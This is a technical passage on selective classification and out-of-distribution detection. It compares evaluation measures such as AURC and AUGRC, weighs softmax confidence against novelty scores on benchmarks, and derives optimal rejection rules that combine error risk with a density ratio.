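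In an example with synthetic data, Franc and colleagues compared three scores using two older measures, the AUROC for novelty detection and OSCR, which relates correct classifications of known classes to accepted novel inputs. The two measures ranked the scores in opposite orders. The researchers then required the system to accept 70% of in-distribution inputs and no more than 20% of novel ones. The score with the best OSCR could not meet these limits. The other two could, with error rates of 14.3% for the score ranked second on both measures and 15.7% for the score with the best AUROC.

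All these curves assume a single threshold. Li and colleagues extend two such measures to rules with two thresholds, and call the extended versions DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

### The test set decides part of the result

The result depends on how many novel inputs the evaluator puts in the test set, even when the network and the score stay the same. Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 misclassified 19.0% of in-distribution images. Its softmax confidence separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 90.4%, and from near novel images with an AUROC of 85.6%. With these figures, the AUGRC formula gives 0.059 if 10% of the test images are novel and 0.21 if half are. The AUGRC rises mostly because the test contains more failures.

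The novel share can also change which score is better. Xia and Bouganis tested the energy score, a novelty score computed from the logits, on the same network. With photographs of textures as the novel inputs, the energy score's AUROC for separating correct predictions from novel inputs was 95.4%, compared with 92.9% for softmax confidence. For separating correct predictions from misclassified inputs, it was 82.1%, compared with 90.4% for softmax confidence. Each score's AUROC on the joint task is the average of its two figures, weighted by the numbers of novel and misclassified inputs. Softmax confidence therefore has the higher joint AUROC when fewer than about 39% of the test images are novel, and the energy score does above that share.

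Here, the energy score would do better than softmax confidence on a test with equal numbers of novel and in-distribution images, such as the main test used by Narasimhan and colleagues, but worse in a deployed system where one input in ten is novel.

The cost weight has a similar effect. In the ten-input example, B has a lower area of joint risk than A only if c is below about 0.06, where accepting a novel input adds almost nothing to the risk. The choice of novel images also matters. Narasimhan and colleagues compared softmax confidence with a combined score on an ImageNet classifier at c = 0.75. The combined score lowered the area from 0.241 to 0.145 when the novel inputs were photographs of faces, but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 when they came from ImageNet-O, a collection chosen to fool a trained network.

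The first version of the measure by Franc and colleagues avoids one of these choices. Each of its two limits applies to a share within a single group, so adding more novel inputs of the same kind doesn't affect the result. Their second version replaces the limit on novel inputs with a minimum precision, the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. Precision depends on how many of the inputs are novel. A rule that accepts 70% of in-distribution inputs and 20% of novel ones has a precision of 97% if a tenth of all inputs are novel and 78% if half are.

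People who run a benchmark cannot know what share of inputs will be novel in every future deployment. Publishing the classifier's accuracy and the two separate AUROCs would largely solve this problem for AUGRC, because readers could then calculate it for whatever share they expect. The effect of the kind of novel input would still have to be tested directly.

### Leaving out the in-distribution errors

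Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for failure detection in 2022, though several of them helped write the criticism of it in 2024. For tests with new classes, they proposed removing every in-distribution input that the classifier gets wrong and computing AURC on only the correct predictions and the novel inputs. They did not want to reward a score for accepting those errors, as novelty tests do, but counting the errors as failures would make it harder to see how the score handles new classes.

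Leaving out the errors is a sensible way to isolate one ability, and they report errors on ordinary test data separately. But the resulting number no longer describes the joint task. Suppose a third score orders the ten inputs EECCCCCCNN, from most to least confident. Without the two errors, the order is CCCCCCNN, which is perfect. On the full set, its two most confident answers are both wrong, its AURC is 0.517, and its AUGRC is 0.22, the average for a random order. Good results on two separate tests don't guarantee a good joint result either, since the tests may need different thresholds.

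Jaeger and colleagues point out that the classifier's accuracy still affects the score after the removal, since a less accurate classifier leaves fewer correct predictions and so a larger share of novel inputs. This is true, but accuracy has less effect than it does on the full set. Suppose a test has 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 novel images, and two classifiers with perfect confidence scores get 95% and 80% of the in-distribution images right. Their AURCs are 0.171 and 0.233 on the full set, and 0.162 and 0.195 after the removal, which roughly halves the difference between them.

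### When the classifier changes too

When two scores rank the predictions of the same classifier on the same test set, AUROC and AUGRC always order the two scores the same way, because the accuracy in the formula is fixed. AURC can still order them differently because of its weights. But many methods also change the classifier, by adding a term to the training objective or by averaging several runs of the network. The classifiers then make different errors, so their AUROCs are computed on different sets of failures.

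*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) describes the AUROC as "blind to the classifier performance". A method can raise it by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to spot. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 90% has a better AUROC than one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 85%, but a worse AUGRC (0.036 versus 0.019). The risk-recall curve has the same weakness. Xia and Bouganis note that a classifier with a single correct prediction would get a perfect area if that prediction had the highest confidence, so they use the measure only to compare scores on a fixed classifier.

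Jaeger and colleagues found a published comparison in which AUROC and AURC rank two methods in opposite orders. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network part to predict whether the classifier is right, had a higher published AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. It also made the classifier more accurate, which AUROC does not measure. On CIFAR-100, dropout had an AURC of 0.0670 against 0.0727 for ConfidNet, where lower is better. Dropout also had the better AURC on CIFAR-10, by a much smaller margin. The AUGRC values that Traub and colleagues later published give the same order as AURC, so AURC's heavy weights did not cause the reversal.

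A more accurate classifier does not always score better, though. Jaeger and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a large pretrained one on house numbers. The large network had higher accuracy (97.3% against 96.1%), but its softmax confidence had a lower AUROC (88.1% against 92.9%). Its AURC was slightly worse, and the AUGRC formula gives almost the same result for both, 0.0035 for the large network and 0.0034 for the small one. The large network made about a third fewer errors, but its confidence was so much worse at detecting them that it accepted about as many, averaged over all thresholds.

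## Whether softmax confidence or a novelty score is enough alone

The simplest rule for the joint task compares one existing score with one threshold. Softmax confidence requires the least extra computation, since an ordinary classifier already produces it. The other candidates are novelty scores, many of which are better than softmax confidence at distinguishing novel inputs from in-distribution ones. But the way a novelty score gains some of that advantage can make it worse at the joint task, and the energy score is a clear example.

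### Where the energy score gets its advantage

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum that the softmax function divides by, and a high value counts in favour of accepting the input:

E = log(exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_K))

Softmax confidence is the exponential of the largest logit divided by the same sum, so

E = (largest logit) − log(softmax confidence)

Adding 10 to every logit leaves softmax confidence unchanged but raises the energy score by 10. This sensitivity helps detect novel inputs, which often produce small logits for every class. The drawback is that if two inputs have the same largest logit, the energy score is higher for the one with lower softmax confidence.

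The lion, tiger and wolf classifier from earlier shows both effects. The last photograph in the table is new, and its logits for lion and tiger are high and nearly equal.

| Photograph | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lion | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| Leopard | 1, 3.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.62 |
| Half-hidden lion | 2, 1.6, 0.5 | 0.53 | 2.64 |
| Lion in striped shadow | 5, 4.8, 1 | 0.54 | 5.61 |

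The energy score ranks the leopard below the clear lion, correcting softmax confidence's mistake. It also ranks the lion in striped shadow first. A novelty detector should accept that photograph because it shows a lion, but accepting it is risky in the joint task because the classifier gives lion and tiger nearly equal probabilities.

Xia and Bouganis found the same effect with their ResNet-50 when the novel inputs were wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist collection. The energy score detected novelty better overall, although it separated novel photographs from correctly classified ones about as well as softmax confidence did, with AUROCs of 94.1% and 94.2% respectively. Its advantage came from the misclassified photographs, which it scored closer to the correct ones than softmax confidence did. About 19% of the in-distribution photographs were misclassified, so each five-point rise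 in the AUROC between misclassified and novel photographs adds almost one point to the overall novelty-detection AUROC, even if nothing else improves.

Some gains do carry over to the joint task. For example, on microscope images of colorectal tissue, the energy score separated novel inputs from correct predictions with an AUROC of 99.1%, against 94.9% for softmax confidence.

### Six scores on one network

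The next table gives AUROCs for the same ResNet-50. Each column compares correct predictions with one kind of failure, and the "novel" column is an average over nine collections of novel images.

| Score | Misclassified | Novel (average) | Near novel | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.4% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 90.5% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 94.9% |
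| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 99.8% |
| Feature norm | 48.1% | 78.2% | 52.3% | 97.4% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 91.3% |

Softmax entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The residual is the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which the training images vary. ViM combines the residual with the energy score.

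The feature norm and the residual detect misclassified inputs no better than guessing. Xia and Bouganis expected this, because both scores ignore the final layer that turns features into class probabilities. Energy and ViM do use the logits, and gain about one point on novel inputs but lose eight to ten on misclassified ones.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the share of inputs that are novel. If the two AUROCs are weighted by the numbers of novel and misclassified inputs, as in the previous section, the energy score beats softmax confidence only when more than about 60% of all inputs are novel, and ViM only when more than about 58% are. Softmax entropy, which is computed from the same probabilities as softmax confidence, beats it when more than about 7% are novel, so it is a reasonable substitute.

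Performance also differs greatly between kinds of novel input, which the averages don't show. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, ViM lets through 0.3% of the noise images, while softmax confidence lets through 57%. On near-novel photographs, ViM lets through 80% and softmax confidence 60%. ViM is therefore the riskier choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of novel input to expect.

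*CORE* (2026) explains this geometrically. The logits reflect only the part of the features that the final layer uses. If a novel input resembles a known class in that part, it gets confident logits, and no score based on logits will flag it. Scores that use all the features can pick up other differences, but they mix these with information about confidence, and their quality depends more on the network's design. Xia and Bouganis therefore blended softmax confidence with the feature norm or the residual.

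### A test across many kinds of failure

Results from one network trained on one dataset are a narrow basis for choosing a score. The FD-Shifts benchmark, introduced by Jaeger and colleagues in 2022, covers six training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs from camera traps, tissue slides, and ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes. Depending on the training set, the test images are ordinary, corrupted, from unseen varieties of known classes, or from new classes.

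The researchers compared three families of scores:

- softmax confidence and entropy, both from a single run and averaged over 50 runs with Monte Carlo dropout;
- three methods that learn a confidence score during training, including ConfidNet;
- two novelty scores, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centres of the known classes.

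They used small convolutional networks and a large pretrained vision transformer, and computed the Mahalanobis distance only for the transformer. The table gives some of its AURCs, where lower is better.

| Test for the vision transformer | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, ordinary images | 0.086 | 0.111 | 0.188 |
| Camera traps, new species | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.360 |
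| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, novel images from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100, novel images from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-100, novel house numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |

Across the benchmark, a softmax score was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. The three learned methods did not generalize well. With the convolutional network on ordinary camera-trap photographs, for instance, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.143, compared with 0.062 for plain softmax confidence (lower is better).

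The novelty scores won some, but not all, of the new-class tests. Those tests favour novelty scores because they leave out misclassified in-distribution images. The wins show that softmax confidence misses some information about novelty, but the Mahalanobis distance might not win on a mixture of errors and novel images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared more scores and found a similar result in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC on convolutional networks and vision transformers. On both kinds of network, simple scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified inputs. For novel inputs, the best family of scores depended on the network and on how far the novel images were from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the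 margin between classes were best for novel inputs close to the training data, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive further away. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct a new input.

### Confidences that round to one

When 32-bit arithmetic rounds high confidences to exactly 1, the resulting ties can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. With two classes, this rounding happens once the logits differ by more than about 17, or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic.

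Rounding does the most damage to accurate networks with large logits. Jaeger and colleagues measured how well softmax confidence separated the vision transformer's correct predictions from its errors. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 69.3% with 16-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 94.9% with 64-bit. On the ImageNet photographs in 13 classes, it rose from 88.9% with 32-bit numbers to 94.4% with 64-bit. For the small convolutional networks, the AUROC hardly changed between 32 and 64 bits.

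The energy score and the maximum logit skip the division that causes these ties, so a comparison in 32-bit arithmetic can unfairly favour them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them all by a constant to shrink the gaps between them. They used 64-bit numbers in their benchmark.

### Averaging several networks

Averaging the probabilities of several networks keeps softmax confidence as the score but improves the probabilities used to compute it. Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on their two merged benchmarks, and a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks had the lowest (best) AURC on both. Its AURC was 0.732 on the benchmark based on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.773 for a single network, and 0.570 on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 0.586.

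These values are high because most of the test images are novel. The CIFAR benchmark has 4,000 in-distribution test images and 29,640 novel ones, so even a perfect ordering would give the single network an AURC of about 0.70. The ensemble lowered AURC by 0.041. Its higher accuracy (79.5% against 74.4%) would alone lower the best possible AURC by only about 0.014, so most of the gain came from a better ordering.

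No method caught every kind of failure. On the CIFAR benchmark, the ensemble raised the AUROC for near novel images from the single network's 72.2% to only 75.5%. The gain came from higher confidence in correct predictions, while confidence on the near novel images stayed about the same. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on extra images from outside its classes, raised the AUROC for photographs of textures from 70.7% to 97.7%. But it was slightly worse than the single network on near novel images, at 71.1%, and worse at catching errors.

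The ranking of the specialised methods varied between collections. On the ImageNet benchmark, OpenMax, which uses a statistical model of unusually distant inputs, raised the AUROC for everyday objects from 83.1% to 88.0% but lowered it for photographs of food from 80.7% to 67.5%. Its AURC for the whole task was worse than that of softmax confidence. Softmax confidence also had weaknesses. When given textures, the CIFAR networks assigned much of their probability to a single class, "forest".

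### Newer vision models

Most of those results come from older networks. Li and colleagues more recently tested both kinds of failure in one test set, using DeiT-B, a vision transformer that classifies 81.8% of ImageNet images correctly. In their AURCs, coverage counts only in-distribution inputs, but accepted novel inputs still add to the risk.

| Score | With near novel images | With far novel images |
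|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| KL matching | 0.249 | 0.093 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| ViM | 0.300 | 0.140 |
| Energy | 0.356 | 0.214 |

Softmax confidence was the best single score with near-novel images. KL matching was slightly better with far ones, but it also uses softmax probabilities, comparing the full set for an input with the typical set for each class. The energy score had a far higher AURC than softmax confidence in both columns. The researchers tuned the novelty methods on validation images that included novel ones, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the result.

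The order was different for a small ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With far novel images, the energy score had an AURC of 0.346, better than softmax confidence at 0.368, and ReAct, another novelty score, did better still at 0.336. Softmax confidence is therefore the safer single choice when errors and near novel inputs are the main problem, but it can do worse than a novelty score when far novel inputs dominate.

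Larger pretrained models lower the risk but don't remove the gap. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L, a large transformer that had already learned general image features. Softmax confidence alone gave AURCs of 0.168 with near novel images and 0.048 with far ones. Adding ReAct as a second score lowered them to 0.146 and 0.039. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best thresholds on the test images, but they suggest that softmax confidence still leaves out usable information.

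Softmax confidence can also fail at detecting misclassified inputs, the half of the joint task where it is normally strongest, when a model that connects images with text classifies images for a task it never trained on. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP this way on 13 data sets, looking only at errors and not at out-of-distribution inputs. How well CLIP's softmax-type score separated correct from incorrect predictions closely followed CLIP's accuracy. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, where CLIP was right 35.8% of the time, the score's AUROC was only 64.1%.

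A different kind of single score measures whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, slightly rotated, blurred and brightened images, among other changes, and measured how stable the predictions were. On clean images, this stability score was worse than softmax confidence at catching errors in every family of networks. For convolutional networks whose pretrained layers stayed fixed, its AUROC averaged 5.7 points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

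A small change to an image can flip the predicted class only if the two largest logits were already close relative to the shift it causes. The original output shows how close they were, and among images with equally close logits, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, about chance. Stability under small changes was more useful against adversarial images, separating them from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%. Softmax confidence reached only 37%, so it usually rated the attacked images as more trustworthy than the clean ones.

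Novelty scores are also poor at catching errors on familiar inputs in tasks other than classification. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that they hardly predict when an object detector will fail on ordinary images, where failures need not involve anything unfamiliar. They do better when the image style changes drastically.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Language models can fail in two similar ways, by answering an ordinary question wrongly or by answering a question that has no valid answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured both failures in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The counterpart of softmax confidence was a score based mainly on the average log-probability of the words in the answer.

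This confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 64% to 84%, but answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of only 54% to 67%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 97% to 99%. This comparison tests novelty detection, not the joint task of rejecting both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, because the answerable group includes questions that the models got wrong.

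In standardized units, the confidence of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, averaged 0.77 on correct answers, −0.23 on wrong answers and −0.05 on unanswerable questions, so it separated correct answers from both kinds of failure. The score from the internal activations averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 on the same three groups, so it barely separated correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly. A system that used only a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would accept all 150 answerable questions in the sample and get about 108 of them wrong.

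The figures of 97% to 99% also overstate how well the activations indicate answerability. The two kinds of question came from different sources, and a simple count of the words in each question separated them with an AUROC of 87%. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from an online forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The internal score's AUROC fell to between 69% and 73%. The models' confidence reached only 50% to 58%, so they answered questions with false assumptions about as confidently as sound ones. Asking a model whether the question's premise was true worked better than confidence on four of the five models, but its AUROC never exceeded 67%.

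## The best possible rejection rule when the distributions are known

Softmax confidence and novelty scores each miss failures that the other catches, so it makes sense to combine them. The best way to do so can be derived exactly if the designer knows how common each input is among in-distribution inputs and among novel ones. No designer knows this, but the derived rule still shows which quantities a practical score should estimate and how much weight to give each.

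### Comparing the cost of accepting and rejecting

The rule depends on three quantities. The conditional risk r(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong on x if x is in-distribution. The density ratio g(x) is the density of novel inputs at x divided by the density of in-distribution inputs at x. The novel share π is the fraction of deployment inputs that are novel.

A density ratio of g(x) = 3 means that a random novel input is three times as likely to fall near x as a random in-distribution one. Most inputs near x may still be in-distribution if novel inputs are rare overall. Let κ = π/(1 − π) be the number of novel inputs for each in-distribution one across all inputs. Near x, there are then κ·g(x) novel inputs for each in-distribution one.

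In 2023, Franc and colleagues assigned a cost to every possible outcome. In the simplest version, a correct prediction costs nothing, a misclassification costs 1, and rejecting an in-distribution input costs d. For a novel input, only the extra cost c of accepting it rather than rejecting it affects the decision, so its rejection can count as free. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of in-distribution and novel inputs, the expected costs at x are:

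- accepting: (1 − π) · p(x) · r(x) + π · q(x) · c
- rejecting: (1 − π) · p(x) · d

The system should reject x when accepting costs more. Dividing both lines by (1 − π) · p(x) turns this comparison into the rule:

reject x if r(x) + c · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > d

The total expected cost is the sum of the costs at each input, and a decision about one input doesn't change the cost of any other, so making the lower-cost choice at every x gives the lowest possible total. When the two costs are equal, either choice is optimal. Where in-distribution inputs never occur, g(x) is infinite and the system always rejects.

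Novel inputs do not affect which class the system should return when it accepts. Any class is equally wrong for a novel input, so the best classifier is still the one with the lowest expected loss on in-distribution data. Even with a worse classifier, the rule is still the best way to decide what to reject, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own chance of error.

### Three inputs

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are novel, so κ is 1/9, and c is 1 and d is 0.2. The table compares three kinds of input, using a group of each that contains 900 in-distribution inputs. The score is the left-hand side of the rule.

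| Input | r | g | Misclassified | Novel | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 3 | 45 | 300 | 345 | 180 | 0.383 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 270 | 10 | 280 | 180 | 0.311 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 180 | 0.061 |

The system rejects A and B, whose scores exceed 0.2, and accepts C. It rejects A because a quarter of the group is out-of-distribution, even though the classifier gets 95% of its in-distribution inputs right. It rejects B because the classifier is wrong too often, even though almost the whole group is in-distribution.

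Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule of the same form in 2023 and describe it as a confidence threshold that varies with the input. If the network's probabilities are exact, r(x) is one minus its softmax confidence, and the system should accept x when the confidence is at least 1 − d + cκ·g(x). For B and C that threshold is 0.81, so the system should accept C, with a confidence of 0.95, and reject B, with 0.70. It should reject A at any confidence, because A's threshold is 1.13 and confidence cannot exceed 1.

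### Chow's rule and density-ratio rejection

With no novel inputs, π is zero and the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule, which rejects x if r(x) > d. In the example, this rule would reject B but accept A and C.

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that when all errors incur the same loss, the best score under Chow's rule is the probability of error rather than a measure of spread such as entropy. The two scores can rank inputs differently when there are more than two classes. For example, class probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 have a lower entropy than 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, but a higher probability of error (0.40 against 0.38).

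If misclassifications aren't penalized, the first term disappears instead, and the system rejects x when g(x) exceeds d/(cκ), which is 1.8 in the example. This rule, called density-ratio rejection, would reject A but accept B and C. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two distributions, the density ratio is also the best possible novelty score, meaning that no other score results in accepting fewer novel inputs while rejecting the same share of in-distribution ones.

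On a graph with g on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, Chow's rule rejects everything above the horizontal line r = 0.2, and density-ratio rejection rejects everything to the right of the vertical line g = 1.8. The joint rule rejects everything above the sloping line that joins the points where those two lines meet the axes. Both simpler rules accept an input with r = 0.15 and g = 0.9, but the joint rule rejects it because its score is 0.25.

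### Limits in place of costs

Designers often can't rate the harm from a misclassified scan, a rejected one and a novel one on the same scale. They may find it easier to set limits, such as a minimum coverage.

Without novel inputs, this choice hardly matters. In their earlier work on ordinary reject options, Franc and colleagues compared three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage for a given selective risk, and the lowest selective risk for a given coverage. All three lead to a threshold on r(x), and the goals differ only in where they put the threshold. (If many inputs lie exactly on it, the system may have to accept a random portion of them to meet the limit.)

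With novel inputs, the weight on g(x) can change as well. The best rule still rejects x when

r(x) + μ · g(x) > λ

but both the weight μ and the threshold λ depend on the goal.

In 2023, Franc and colleagues set one limit on the accepted share of in-distribution inputs and another on the accepted share of novel inputs. Part of the proof for this case is an exchange argument. Suppose the system accepts one input and rejects another that has a lower r and no higher g. It could accept the second input more often and the first less often, keeping the number of accepted in-distribution inputs the same. That would lower the error rate without letting in more novel inputs, so the original rule was not optimal. A similar argument with three inputs shows that the boundary between accepting and rejecting must be a straight line.

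The weight μ penalizes accepting novel inputs and is high enough to keep the system within its limit. If the limit is so loose that the system would meet it without this penalty, μ is zero and Chow's rule is optimal. The same form of rule is best when the designer sets a minimum precision instead of a maximum share of novel inputs.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, replace the limit on novel inputs with a weighted sum. They minimize (1 − α) times the selective risk plus α times the share of novel inputs accepted, where the selective risk counts only in-distribution inputs. The system has to accept at least a share φ of in-distribution inputs. This version has an explicit weight:

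μ = α · φ / (1 − α)

The φ appears because selective risk is an average over accepted inputs. At the minimum coverage, the system accepts a share φ of in-distribution inputs, so each error raises the selective risk 1/φ times as much as it would raise the error rate over all in-distribution inputs. Multiplying everything by φ/(1 − α) gives r(x) a weight of 1 and g(x) the weight above. With α at 0.5, the weight on g(x) is 0.9 when the system must accept 90% of in-distribution inputs and 0.5 when it must accept half.

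Narasimhan and colleagues also minimize a weighted sum of accepted errors and accepted novel inputs, but they limit the fraction of all inputs that the system may reject. Their weight on g(x) depends on this limit and on π. In the 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues consider this dependence on π a drawback of limiting total rejections, because π is usually unknown and may change. Their own weight doesn't depend on π. They add that limiting total rejections gives no formula for the weight, so the designer has to search for it using data on novel inputs.

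These are practical advantages, but the choice also depends on which resource is scarce. If a hospital has only two doctors to review rejected scans, a novel scan takes as much of their time as a familiar one. A limit on total rejections therefore fits that hospital better than a limit on rejected in-distribution scans.

### How the constraint changes the order

The two kinds of limit can disagree about which input to reject first. Suppose that errors and accepted novel inputs cost the same and that the total coverage is fixed. The system should then reject the inputs with the highest probability of failure. For each in-distribution input near x there are r(x) + κ·g(x) failures and 1 + κ·g(x) inputs in all, so that probability is

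(r(x) + κ·g(x)) / (1 + κ·g(x))

The ratio is 345/1,200, or 0.288, for A and 280/910, or 0.308, for B. B should therefore go first, although the cost-based rule gives A the higher score.

Each order is right under its own constraint. If the system may reject 900 in-distribution inputs, rejecting them from group A removes 345 failures and rejecting them from group B removes 280. If it may reject 900 inputs of any kind, A removes about 259 failures and B removes 277. The novel inputs in group A count toward the second limit but not the first.

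The best rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a novel input is three times as bad as misclassifying a known one, the expected loss per accepted input is 0.79 for A and 0.33 for B, so the system should reject A first even when total coverage is fixed.

The probability of failure looks unlike the weighted sums above, but the two are consistent. Requiring it to exceed a threshold t is the same as requiring

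r(x) + κ(1 − t) · g(x) > t

This is again a straight line, but its slope changes with the threshold. In the example, the weight on g is 0.089 when t is 0.2 and 0.078 when t is 0.3. A and B have equal scores at a weight of 0.086, which lies between the two.

Suppose the designer works out the weight for t = 0.2 and keeps it. The blend scores A at 0.317 and B at 0.309. This order does no harm at first because the system rejects both. Later the reviewers have less time, so the designer raises the threshold to reject fewer inputs, and the system accepts B before A. The best rule at t = 0.3 instead accepts A, which it scores at 0.283, and rejects B, which it scores at 0.308.

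A single score is therefore enough for any given costs or limits, because thresholding some weighted sum of r and g is optimal. In some cases, the same score is optimal at every coverage. This is true of the probability of failure when both failures cost the same and the limit is on total coverage, and of r + cκ·g when the costs are fixed and the limit is on in-distribution coverage. But no single weight on g is right for all of these goals, and for some goals the right weight changes along the curve.

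The synthetic example in the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The inputs are single numbers from three classes, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the novel inputs cluster tightly around 3. A classifier is most accurate near 3, where its error rate on in-distribution inputs is only 9%. A score based on r alone therefore ranks many novel inputs as safe, so it was the only one of the three scores that could not meet the limits.

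The other two scores were g alone and r + 0.2g. The second did better, with an error rate of 14.3%, and choosing the weight to suit the limits reduced this to 13.3%. The researchers then replaced the limit on novel inputs with a minimum precision of 90%. When a quarter of all inputs are novel and the system accepts the required 70% of in-distribution inputs, it can accept up to about 23% of the novel inputs. With this looser limit, the adjustable blend's error rate fell to 12.9%. The error rates of the two fixed scores didn't change, because only their thresholds could be adjusted and the 70% requirement had already set those.

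### When softmax confidence contains no information about novelty

The best rule needs g(x), so a score that depends only on r(x) can fail. Narasimhan and colleagues constructed an example where softmax confidence fails completely. In their example, one class is missing from the training data, and the known classes are equally likely at every input.

Suppose the known classes are lion, tiger and wolf, and the unknown class is leopard. A perfectly trained network gives each known class a probability of one third, whatever the input. One photograph may have a 90% chance of showing a leopard and another a 1% chance, but both get a confidence of 0.33, so any threshold either accepts every photograph or rejects every one. For any threshold, there is a version of the problem in which the system accepts everything when it should reject everything, or the reverse.

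This case is extreme, since nobody would deploy a classifier that is wrong on two thirds of familiar inputs. It also covers only novelty detection, with no penalty for misclassification. But accurate classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Inputs A and C both have a conditional risk of 0.05, and so a confidence of 0.95, but the best rule rejects one and accepts the other.

The error comes from scaling the known-class probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a photograph has a 30% chance of showing a lion, 10% a tiger and 60% a leopard. A perfect network trained only on lions and tigers divides the lion and tiger probabilities by their sum and gives "lion" a confidence of 0.75, although that answer has only a 30% chance of being right. More training on the known classes can't correct this, because the network learns to estimate the probability of a lion given that the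 animal belongs to a known class, and 0.75 is the correct value for that.

Multiplying 0.75 by the 40% chance that the animal belongs to a known class gives back the 30%. In general, the probability that a prediction is correct is

(1 − r(x)) · 1/(1 + κ·g(x))

where the first factor is the ideal softmax confidence and the second is the probability that x is in-distribution. For A this is 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71, and for B it is 0.70 × 0.99, or 0.69. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the maximum logit can fail in the same way, because it also contains no information about the distribution of novel inputs. How a designer might estimate g from data is a separate problem, and a hard one.

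### Comparing correct predictions with wrong ones

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) derive an optimal score without separating misclassified inputs from out-of-distribution ones. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the inputs that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The best score for an input x is the density of the first group at x divided by the density of the second. Among all rules that accept the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

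Any score that puts the inputs in the same order works equally well, including the odds that the prediction is correct. If every novel input counts as a wrong prediction, those odds are

(1 − r(x)) / (r(x) + κ·g(x))

They come to 2.5 for A, 2.3 for B and 15.5 for C, so the rule again rejects B first. Ranking by the probability of failure gives the same order. A limit on total coverage and a limit on the share of correct predictions accepted therefore lead to the same ranking when all failures are equally bad.

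The likelihood-ratio view can also handle covariate-shifted inputs. The rule based on r and g has no obvious way to handle a correctly classified sketch of a lion, since r describes only in-distribution inputs and g compares them with novel ones. Heng and Soh's version groups the sketch with the correct predictions. But because it pools the failures, a designer can no longer penalize novel inputs more heavily than ordinary errors. The ratio still depends on π, because the share of novel inputs affects the distribution of wrong predictions.

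Heng and Soh prove that softmax confidence is optimal if it equals the chance of a correct prediction at every x. This is consistent with the counterexample because the condition has to hold for the mixture of inputs at deployment. For input A, the confidence would have to be 0.71, but a network perfectly calibrated on in-distribution data outputs 0.95.

They also turned the ratio into practical scores, including Δ-KNN, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training images that the classifier got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. They tested it on a CLIP model with ImageNet and six shifted versions of it. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score, which ignores whether the training images were classified correctly, had an average AURC of 0.098. Δ-KNN lowered this to 0.059, compared with 0.084 for the softmax score. The gap between the two largest logits, which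 needs no training images, did slightly better at 0.057, and adding it to Δ-KNN gave 0.050.

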